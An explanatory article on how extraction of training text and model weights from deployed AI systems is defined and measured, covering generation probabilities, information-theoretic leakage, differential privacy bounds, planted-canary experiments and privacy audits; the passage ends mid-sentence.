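# Measuring the extraction of training data and model weights from deployed AI systems

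## What can be extracted, and what a measurement has to specify

People can sometimes get an AI model to reveal text from its training data, such as a news article, a novel or somebody's phone number. They can also sometimes recover some or all of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Both are usually called "extraction", and the developer intended neither. Researchers studied the leakage of training text for years before copyright lawyers took an interest. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) put the number of pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright at more than one hundred. Published figures for how much has leaked vary widely, sometimes even for the same model, and much of the variation comes from what the investigators counted and how.

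### How a model stores and produces text

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that runs them. During training, the developer's software works through a huge body of text, the training data, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text better. The weights then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, stress that even the people who build models typically cannot say where in the weights a given piece of information sits. An investigator checking for a leaked novel therefore has to run the model and study its output, because the text can't be found by searching the file of weights.

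A model handles text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta. At each step one token had by far the highest probability, and choosing it every time reproduced text from the first Harry Potter novel word for word. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same output on every run. Many systems instead sample the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts.

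The generation probability of a text is the chance that the model, given a certain prompt, produces that text in one attempt. It is the product of the token probabilities, each worked out with the earlier tokens already in place. For three tokens:

P(t₁t₂t₃ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂)

In this example with invented figures, a model is given the prompt "The dog barked at the", and the continuation being measured is "cat next door". The most likely first token is "cat", with probability 0.5. After "cat", the most likely token is a full stop, at 0.4, while "next" has 0.2. After "next", "door" has 0.9. The probability of generating the phrase is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, so sampling will produce it in about nine attempts out of a hundred. Greedy decoding never produces it, because it always picks the full stop after "cat". An investigator who samples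 will therefore correctly report 9%, and one who uses greedy decoding will correctly report zero.

The length of a passage also strongly affects how likely a model is to reproduce it. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of fifty tokens, it will produce the whole sequence with a probability of about 0.005, or once in two hundred attempts. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.6. Ordinary prose allows several reasonable next words at most points, so a model that regularly reproduces a long passage from a short prompt was very probably trained on that passage.

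### Four events that share a name

Someone who gets a model to reproduce text from its training data obtains a paragraph, an address or, in the extreme case, a book, but is no closer to having the model itself. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes extraction, in which the user intends to obtain the copy, from regurgitation, in which the model outputs the copy regardless of the user's intent, and reconstruction, in which someone obtains the copy from the model by any means, including means other than ordinary generation. The distinction matters in practice. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over near-exact copies of its articles in GPT-4's output, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts and that normal users don't do this.

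In parameter recovery, someone sends a model specially chosen queries and uses the answers to calculate some of its weights, or facts about them such as the size of a layer. The American standards agency NIST (2025) calls this "model extraction". It usually recovers only fragments of the model. NIST's example from commercial language models is an internal dimension and a single layer of weights, far less than anyone would need to run the model.

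In distillation, someone trains a second model on the first one's answers. The result is a working model with its own weights, whose behaviour resembles the original's to some degree. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, warns that a distilled model may keep the original's capabilities but lose its safety guardrails.

Weight theft means copying the stored weights without permission. The thief has the model itself and, with a program to run it, can use it without the owner's service or monitoring. The thief is also better placed than any outside user to search the model for training text because, as NIST points out, knowing the weights makes more powerful attacks possible.

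Sources use the terms for these events inconsistently. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, uses both "model theft" and "model extraction" to mean building an imitation of a model by querying it, without stealing any files. Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), uses "model extraction" for both copying a model's function and discovering its internal design. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized taking of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. This definition describes distillation, as the policy institute IAPS says in its commentary *AI Distillation Attacks*, but the bill's opening findings also list model weights among the things such attacks acquire. A company that announces a "model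 extraction attack" could therefore mean that an outsider worked out one layer of its model, or that a competitor trained a model on millions of its model's answers.

The Center for Data Innovation considers the bill's definition too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. For measurement, the objection seems right, because two firms could send identical queries and train identical models, but under that definition only the one whose contract forbade it would have carried out an extraction.

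Users can sometimes get a service to disclose its hidden instructions, or a document that someone supplied for the task at hand. This can look like training data extraction, but the text was already in the conversation, so its appearance in the output is not evidence about the training data. NIST classifies this separately, as prompt and context stealing.

### Membership, memorization and extraction

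A text that was in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. Membership inference is a test that guesses whether a given text is a member. The same passage often circulates in slightly different versions, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) instead count a text as a member if the training data contained anything within a stated number of differences from it.

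Memorization is a stronger condition than membership. It means that the weights hold information about that specific text, and its sign is an unusually high probability of generating the text. Extraction is stronger again, because the model has to reproduce the memorized text in its output. Extraction therefore implies memorization, and memorization implies membership, but the reverse implications don't hold. Lemley and Cooper report results for two books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. A short prompt from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel yielded a near-exact copy of the whole book. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* yielded a plausible story that was not Kadrey's, so a member need not be extractable. The model may still have memorized some of *Sandman Slim*, because weights can encode a text that none of the prompts tried will bring out.

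The first implication holds for extraction, but an output can match a training text without being extracted. A capable chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with a public training corpus, using 3,000 training texts and 3,000 others. It repeated both groups at the same near-perfect rate, so someone who tested only the training texts could have mistaken this repetition for extraction.

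### Three levels of access

Deployed systems, meaning models used by people other than their developers, vary widely in openness. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama. An investigator can then run a passage through the model and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each actual next token. The product is the exact probability of generating the passage. This method requires no text generation, so it works even when the probability is far too small for the passage ever to appear through sampling.

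Some programming interfaces return probabilities along with the answer, which makes part of this calculation possible for as many tokens as the provider reports. NIST lists restricting these probabilities as a defence, but notes that doing so can interfere with legitimate uses.

A chat page shows only finished text, so the investigator has to repeat the prompt and count successes. If a thousand independent attempts all fail, that rules out, at the usual 95% level, only generation probabilities above roughly 0.3%. Lemley and Cooper note that filters and prompt processing may keep a text from appearing even though the model has memorized it. A test through a chat page therefore tests the whole service, and its result can change when the provider changes a filter but not the weights.

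### What a measurement has to state

Another person can check an extraction figure if the report states the target, the access, the procedure, the success rule, the query budget and the error rate.

The target is a particular model together with the texts, or the part of the weights, that the investigator is trying to extract. General statements about "AI models" are of little use here. Lemley and Cooper mention estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but they caution that these are averages from specific experiments and can change considerably with the model, data or method. Access is one of the levels just described. The procedure covers the choice of prompts, the decoding rule and the scoring method. Prompts need the closest scrutiny because they can reveal the answer.

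The success rule defines what counts as a successful extraction. For training text, it sets a minimum length and a tolerance for differences. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A near-verbatim rule also accepts a small, stated number of differences; Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits. For parameter recovery, the rule must specify how close the calculated parameters have to be to the real ones. Distillation needs a test of whether the copy behaves like the original model.

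The query budget is the number of attempts allowed. If a text has generation probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The phrase about the cat, at 0.09, needs 32 attempts for a 95% chance. The fifty-token passage, at 0.9 per token, needs about 580 for the same chance. Cooper and colleagues consider a text with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Even a probability that low can be evidence of memorization, if it is well above what the model assigns to comparable text it never saw. But a 95% chance of producing the text would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. They therefore call a text extractable only if it is memorized and comes out with near certainty within a realistic budget.

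The most important error rate is the false-positive rate, which is how often the procedure reports a leak, or a member, where there is none. Researchers can measure it by running the same procedure on non-members, such as books published after training ended. The false-negative rate is harder to measure, because a text that fails the test may still be in the weights.

A 2026 dispute shows how much a result can depend on these items. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from commercial models after getting past their safeguards. Cooper objects that its success rule counted any run of five matching words, and that the prompts contained names, events and sometimes exact phrases from the passages sought. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the paper claimed that 20–51% of the book was memorized but reported no run longer than 20 words from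 the passage in question. The paper did not repeat the whole procedure on books that could not have been in the models' training data. It also did not report the cost, which Cooper estimates at about $11,500 for one of the three models.

Cooper is not a neutral critic, having published competing measures and co-written the three other works on memorization cited above, but the objections are specific enough to check. Cooper accepts the paper's long matches, up to around 460 words, as genuine extraction, but nobody can tell from the published results how much of the 85–90% is memorization.

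Even a measurement that specifies all six items leaves open whether the amount extracted is enough to matter. The answer to a membership question is a single bit, yes or no, but NIST observes that this alone can invade someone's privacy if the records come from a study of patients with a rare disease. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization requires a near-exact copy of "a substantial portion" of the training text. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that proof of memorization does not settle whether there was copying in the legal sense. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy of a work inside a model only where it is straightforward to extract (Lemley has previously represented AI companies in such cases). For weights, the amount extracted can range from one layer's dimension to the complete file.

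## What theory says about a single bit of leakage

Any rule about how much a model may leak needs a unit, and the natural one is the bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a secret is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values, ten well-chosen questions are enough to identify it, because each answer halves the number of candidates. A rule that not a single bit may leak would forbid all use of a model if it applied to the weights, though something close to it makes sense for one patient's record.

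### Two ways to count a leak

Computer scientists usually measure a leak by how much it reduces an attacker's uncertainty. They express uncertainty as Shannon entropy:

H = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the secret has value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. For a secret with n equally likely values, H is log₂ n bits. The leak is the entropy before the attacker sees the output minus the average entropy afterwards. This difference is the mutual information between the secret and the output.

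Geoffrey Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, pointed out that a secret can have very high Shannon entropy and still be easy to guess. He proposed basing the measure of leakage on V, the probability that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and min-entropy leakage is how much the output lowers it. One bit of min-entropy leakage therefore means the attacker's chance of guessing correctly has doubled.

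Smith compared two programs that handle a random secret number, here 64 bits long. Program A prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. Program B always prints only the last nine bits of the secret.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | about 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret afterwards | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 36 quadrillion |

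Program B is slightly worse than A by mutual information, but A is far worse by min-entropy leakage, and anyone who had to protect the secret would agree with the min-entropy ranking. Program A reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, which mutual information obscures because it is an average. A model that recites a few training texts perfectly and reveals little about the rest leaks in much the same way.

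Min-entropy can also assign nearly the same leakage to programs that pose different risks. Smith considered a third program, which always prints all but the last three bits of the secret. Its min-entropy leakage is almost the same as A's, but it always leaves eight candidates. An attacker allowed several guesses would prefer this program, but one who would set off an alarm with a wrong guess might prefer A, because the attacker can tell from A's output when it has revealed the whole secret.

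Multiplying the bits per query by the number of queries also does not reliably give the total leakage. Suppose the secret is a random whole number from 1 to 1,048,576. "Is it 500?" and "Is it greater than 500,000?" each leak one bit of min-entropy. Twenty well-chosen "greater than" questions identify the number, but twenty guesses at its exact value raise the chance of naming it to only about 1 in 50,000.

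### The limit on any yes/no test

Research on training data mostly concerns a narrower question, which is how much one record can change what a model reveals. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this. The developer adds random noise during training, so that the finished model would have been nearly as likely without the record as with it. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes, the method has to satisfy

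P(outcome in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S, without it) + δ

and the same inequality with the two datasets swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stricter. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, showed that this definition is equivalent to a limit on the errors of every possible yes/no test. If S is the set of outcomes that lead a membership test to answer "yes", the inequality becomes

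true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

where the true-positive rate is the share of actual members that the test identifies. Swapping the datasets gives a second limit:

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ

Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and δ is small enough to ignore. The most it can achieve is then:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
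|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the test can hardly do better than flagging people at random. At ε = 8, the first inequality sets no limit, because its bound is 2,981%, and the second sets almost none.

These figures are upper limits for any attacker, so a real test may fall far below them. The limit also depends on the kind of noise. Suppose a developer adds bell-curve noise once, to the finished weights, in an amount that a standard conversion formula certifies as ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001. The attacker then has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most about 1.45 standard deviations apart. At 1% false positives, the true-positive rate can be at most about 19%, not 99.97%. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues,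 2025) calls the existing translations from privacy parameters to concrete risks overly pessimistic and inconsistent.

A large ε can be unsafe. In randomized response, a survey technique, each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with some fixed probability and gives the opposite answer otherwise. *SoK* (2026), a paper on reconstructing people's records from synthetic data, points out that randomized response with 90% true answers satisfies differential privacy at an ε of about 2.2. It gives the ε of the 2020 US Census as about 19.61.

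A differential privacy guarantee is stronger than a cap on the number of bits leaked. In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved that differential privacy limits mutual information, but that a limit on mutual information doesn't guarantee differential privacy. With Miguel Andrés, they reached a matching conclusion for min-entropy leakage in *Differential Privacy* (2011). To see why the reverse fails, suppose a hospital with a million patient records picks one at random and publishes it in full. It has given away only about a millionth of its information, but that patient's record is fully disclosed. Whatever the value of ε, this release satisfies differential privacy only if δ is at least one in a million, so δ needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

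Guarantees also weaken each time someone uses the data again. Kairouz and colleagues start from the basic rule that k releases with the same ε and δ have a combined guarantee of kε and kδ at worst, so thirty releases at ε = 0.1 could amount to ε = 3. For a model trained in this way, a release is a training run, so a developer who trains five successive versions on the same records has to count all five. Users can query the model as often as they like without weakening the guarantee, because nothing they compute from its answers can reveal more about the training data than the weights already do.

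### Recovering a whole record

It takes less protection to stop someone recovering a record than to stop them recognizing one. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, imagined an attacker who has the weights, knows the training method and already holds every training record except one. Few real attackers know so much, but a defence that stops this one will stop the others too. Balle and colleagues call a training method reconstruction-robust if no such attacker can come within a stated error of the missing record with a probability above a stated limit, γ. They proved that ε-differential privacy (with δ = 0) guarantees a limit of

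γ = κ × e^ε

where κ is the success rate of the best blind guess, by someone who ignores the model altogether.

Suppose the missing record is a random nine-digit number. A blind guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and ε = 8 limits an attacker's chance to about 3 in a million. The same ε permits a nearly perfect membership test. The factor e^ε is 2,981 in both cases, but it applies to a 1% false-positive rate in the membership test and to a one-in-a-billion chance in the reconstruction. In Smith's terms, ε = 8 allows about 11.5 bits of min-entropy leakage about the record, which contains about 30 bits.

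This protection shrinks as the attacker's prior knowledge grows. If the attacker already knows six of the nine digits, κ is one in a thousand and the formula gives 2.98, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Balle and colleagues also proved that when only two candidates remain, any method that reliably prevents exact reconstruction must satisfy differential privacy. An attacker who knows everything about a patient except whether an HIV test was positive faces only two candidates, so the length of the medical record adds no protection.

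The formula is also weak because κ is the success rate for guessing the easiest record, which may be much higher than the rate for the record actually recovered. If 1% of the records in a database are identical blank forms, κ is at least 0.01, and at ε = 5 the formula sets no limit. An attacker could then recover a long and unusual record without contradicting the guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) avoids this by calculating the blind-guess rate for the particular attack.

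Balle and colleagues tested reconstruction on small image classifiers. They trained thousands of them, each on the known images plus a different extra one, then trained another network to work out the extra image from the weights. It recovered recognizable images from unprotected classifiers. Differential privacy defeated the attack with a negligible loss of accuracy, even at values of ε much larger than those needed against membership inference. With strong privacy, the attack produced realistic handwritten digits that were completely wrong, so a convincing picture has to be compared with the original before it counts as evidence of a leak. The attack also failed whenever the attacker didn't know the classifier's random starting weights, so its failure against protected models is weaker evidence of protection than the theorem.

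The safe size of the privacy budget depends on how much there is to reconstruct. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, express the budget as a related number, ρ. Membership tests fail only when ρ is well below 1. For a record of d independent numbers, they proved that accurate reconstruction is impossible as long as ρ is well below d. They also built an attack on linear regression, a simple statistical model, that succeeds once ρ is well above d. The gap between 1 and d can be wide, since even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 numbers. But Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, which may be far smaller because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Their attack covers only linear regression, so it does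 not establish the threshold for a language model.

Experiments on synthetic data are consistent with this. *SoK* reports that membership tests on two synthetic data generators kept improving up to ε = 1,000, while reconstruction stopped improving early. The paper warns that this levelling-off was measured but is not guaranteed. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) proves that in one setting, preventing reconstruction is much easier than resisting membership inference.

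### One bit of a medical record, one bit of a weight file

For training data, a single yes/no answer can do all the harm, as in NIST's example of the rare-disease study, and a limit of one bit would not prevent it. Suppose that 1% of a town's residents are in the dataset. Before any test, an attacker's uncertainty about whether a given resident is included is only about 0.08 bits, because the answer is very probably no. A model that revealed the answer with certainty would leak about 0.08 bits of mutual information and about 0.01 bits of min-entropy, both well under the limit. A rule for training data therefore has to limit what any test can establish about any one person, as differential privacy does, rather than the number of bits leaked.

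Even this limit can't be zero. If ε and δ were both zero, changing one record would not affect which model training was likely to produce. Every record in the dataset could then be changed, one at a time, with no effect, so the model would have learned nothing from the data.

A one-terabyte weight file contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking one bit reveals very little of it. Any answer that a user could not have predicted reveals something about the weights, because it rules out some of their possible values. Smith's results also show that a system that always gives the same answer to the same question leaks at most log₂ of the number of possible answers. For an answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 8,300 bits, or one kilobyte. Conveying the whole file would take nearly a billion such answers, even if none of their content were redundant.

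In practice much of it would be redundant, and many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. But an attacker may want only one layer or an imitation of the model, and either needs far less information than the whole file. The 8 trillion figure shows that a rule of "no bit may leak" is unworkable for weights, but a small leak could still be harmful.

Cryptographers treat a one-bit leak as a real failure. In a standard test of an encryption scheme, an attacker submits two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and has to guess which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time. If any practical attack does better by more than a negligible margin, the scheme has failed, even though the attacker has learned at most one bit. Balle and colleagues describe membership inference as the same kind of test, with two candidate records in place of the messages.

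This standard suits encryption because an encrypted message should be useless to anyone without the key, but a model's answer should be useful to the person who asked, and it is useful because it depends on the weights. In that respect the weights resemble the key, and cryptographers tolerate more leakage about the key than their test might suggest. A few messages together with their encrypted versions usually contain enough information to identify the key, but the scheme remains secure because nobody can do the calculation in a realistic time. Smith's measures ignore this difficulty because they assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, and he names combining the two approaches as future work. Because developers of language models don't deliberately build in this difficulty, as cipher designers do, only experiments can show how much an attacker can work out from the answers.

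The best argument for a strict threshold is that small leaks add up. Thirty-three well-chosen yes/no answers are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves something similar for training data. In the paper, an attacker runs a membership test on each record in a list of candidates and keeps those that the test flags. If 1,000 of 100 million candidates were training records, a test with a false-positive rate of one in 10 billion would probably produce no false positives. If it also caught half of the members, it would recover about 500 training records. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would mix them with about a million false positives.

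The proof makes the strong assumptions that the attacker designs the distribution the training data come from and that the list contains every record that could be in the training set. Nobody has such a list for ordinary prose, but anyone can write out every possible phone number or national identity number. Together with the two-candidate result, this makes a near-zero threshold reasonable for diagnoses, identity numbers and membership of sensitive datasets. This reasoning does not apply to weights, for which a useful threshold would have to specify which facts about the model must not be extracted, and to what accuracy.

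### How many bits a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used compression to measure how much a model can memorize in total. A model that assigns a text probability P can be used to compress it to about log₂(1/P) bits. If training on a text makes it more compressible, the model has retained information about it. With ordinary prose, some of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language. To exclude this, the researchers trained models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn.

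Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. Morris and colleagues trained models of the GPT-2 design, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these sequences and added up the bits saved for each set. The total rose with the amount of data until it reached a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, and their headline figure is about 3.6. Doubling the file size thus raised capacity by only 9%, which is another reason not to treat all the bits in a weight file as equally valuable.

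The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented facts. Morris and colleagues regard their measurements as lower bounds, since training may not find the best weights, and caution that the results may not hold for other data or designs.

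Capacity is also a poor guide to leakage. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, assuming the per-parameter figure still applies to a model 400 times larger than any they used to measure it. Spread evenly, that would be a tenth of a bit for each 50-token passage, but it is also enough to store 7,000 novels of half a megabyte each without compression. The average would be the same whether the model held a trace of everything or thousands of books word for word.

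When Morris and colleagues switched to real web text, their models stored details of individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly replaced those details with general patterns. The models retained passages with rare words best. In one mostly English training set, the passage with the rarest words was in Japanese. It had the third-highest memorization score, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token.

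The information a model holds also differs from what an outsider can extract from it. In some of the runs on web text, a simple membership test scored 0.97 at telling whether a passage was in the training data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompting the same models with the openings of training passages extracted none of the passages.

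## Experiments with planted secrets and membership tests

A theorem can limit what any attacker could learn from a model, but only an experiment shows how much a particular model leaks. In the most reliable experiments, a researcher generates a random secret, called a canary, adds it to the training data, trains the model, and then checks whether the model favours the canary over other secrets that were equally likely to be chosen. Because the canary is chosen at random, general knowledge can't help the model predict it, so any clear preference for it must come from training.

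### Scoring a planted secret

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model, with about 600,000 parameters, on the result. They then calculated the probability the model gave to the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the planted number ranked first.

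They convert the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

In a model that never trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the rank also gives the probability of a false alarm. For a nine-digit number:

| Rank | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion |
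| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |

The highest possible exposure depends on the number of candidates, so scores for different kinds of secret are not comparable. Carlini and colleagues also tested real secrets in emails from the energy company Enron. They extracted a nine-digit social security number with an exposure of 32, but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36. The maximum exposure for a sixteen-digit card number is about 53, so the model had memorized it less completely than the social security number.

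The estimated exposure of a nine-digit number can be 32, even though the true maximum is 29.9. Ranking every candidate takes a great deal of computation, so Carlini and colleagues usually estimated exposure by fitting a curve to the scores of a sample. This estimate has no upper limit and keeps rising as the secret's score improves relative to those of the other candidates. They trained a series of models that memorized a nine-digit canary to different degrees, and could always extract it when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

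A top-ranked secret may still not appear in ordinary use. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, the planted number started with 2, but the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0. Greedy decoding from that prompt would have missed the number, even though it ranked first out of a billion, and they needed a search guided by the model's probabilities to recover it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure because comparing probabilities can show that the true code is slightly more likely than the alternatives, even when none of the generated text contains it.

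### What partial recovery is worth

If a secret nine-digit number has rank 1,000, anyone who can see the model's probabilities can cut the list of a billion candidates to a thousand. Someone who knows six of the nine digits is also left with a thousand, so both have 19.9 of the secret's 29.9 bits. How much harm this does depends on how many guesses they can make. A bank that locks an account after three attempts would probably stop either of them, but someone who can check guesses on their own computer would get through the whole list almost instantly.

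A near-verbatim rule works well for prose but poorly for numbers. In the experiment with 281265017, the model's second most likely number was 281265117, about a fifteenth as likely as the secret, and the next seven were also close variants. A number with one wrong digit won't open an account. But if the attacker knows that exactly one digit is wrong, only 81 corrections are possible, so the wrong number supplies 23.6 of the secret's 29.9 bits. Reports on leaked numbers should therefore state how many candidates remain, because "eight digits out of nine" leaves nine candidates if the attacker knows which digit is wrong and 81 if not.

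Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure partial memorization differently, by counting the tokens in a passage that are not the model's top prediction. A nine-digit identity number with two such tokens scores 2 out of 9, and a passage that greedy decoding reproduces perfectly scores 0. They find that the correct token is often among the model's top five or ten predictions even when it isn't the first, and they describe about 90% of training sequences as partially memorized. That percentage is hard to interpret as leakage because a model also correctly predicts many tokens in text it has never seen, and a count of misses, unlike exposure, includes no baseline for how well the model would do from general knowledge alone.

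### Planted text in larger models

The model in the nine-digit experiment was tiny and went through its data many times. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on emails from millions of users. They planted canaries containing random words among a billion sequences, repeating each canary between one and 10,000 times. The canaries repeated least often left no measurable trace. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10, which means the model ranked the canary above all but one in a thousand alternatives. That is far too low to extract it.

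Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, applied the design to general-purpose language models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on web text with added material, such as book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the added material, so that the number of copies would be accurate. The items inserted zero times serve as controls, because they come from the same sources as the other items and were left out at random.

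The number of copies alone was a poor predictor of memorization. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. It also memorized more than the smaller model did from the same data. When Wei and colleagues confined the added material to the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of memorizing it. Confining it to the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies throughout training.

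Whether a passage counted as memorized also depended on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller training set, a test based on output probabilities detected memorization of Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training data, but a test that required exact reproduction detected none until there were sixteen copies.

The attacker's background knowledge also made a large difference. At sixteen copies, someone who already knew most of a person's biography could infer a missing detail nearly every time, while someone who knew only the name did much worse. In the chats, each username belonged to a speaker with a personality profile. The model performed at about chance when it had to match a username to one of ten profiles, but when it had to match a profile to one of ten usernames, it was right up to 34% of the time, with the best result for chats with 64 copies. Testing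 only the first direction would have missed this leak, so Wei and colleagues treat all their results as lower bounds.

### Audits of privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the success of every possible membership test, so a test that exceeds the limit proves that the guarantee is false. This is the idea behind privacy auditing. *ContextLeak* (2025), which applies it to private examples in a model's prompt, gives the usual formula. Ignoring δ, epsilon must be at least the larger of

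ln(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

and

ln((1 − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − true-positive rate))

Suppose a test identifies 20% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. The first expression then gives a lower bound on ε of ln 20, or about 3, so a developer who claimed ε = 1 has made a mistake, perhaps in the program that adds the noise. If the developer claimed ε = 8, the audit is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it, because a better test might give a higher figure.

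Estimating the error rates also requires training many models, which is infeasible for large language models. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the test classifies every one correctly. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the result only supports a lower bound on epsilon of a little under 6.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to manage with a single model. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses how each coin landed. If the training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the probability of guessing any one coin correctly is at most

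e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

For ε = 1, the auditor's expected accuracy is at most 73%. More than about 755 correct guesses out of 1,000 would therefore be surprising, and an auditor who got 800 right could conclude that ε is at least about 1.25. The auditor may also skip uncertain cases, and 100 guesses that are all correct support a lower bound of about 3.5.

One-run audits tend to understate the leak. The canaries share a model and can interfere with each other, and according to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), even improved canaries leave these audits weaker than audits with many runs. For training with a guarantee of ε = 4, *UniAud* (2025) cites lower bounds of only about 1.3 for the best earlier audits that used only the model's outputs and about 2.2 for audits with access to its internals. In experiments on image models, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*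 (2025) found that a later statistical procedure by Mahloujifar and colleagues consistently gave higher lower bounds than the original one-run method. When valid audits of the same model give different lower bounds, the highest is the most informative.

Whether an audit finds anything can depend on the choice of canary. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on the Enron emails. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. They used a common method that saves computation by adjusting only a small number of added weights. They planted 3,000 canaries in the training data and kept another 3,000 of the same kind out of it. Each canary's score was the logarithm of its probability after fine-tuning minus the logarithm before, which removes most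 of the advantage of text that was already easy to predict.

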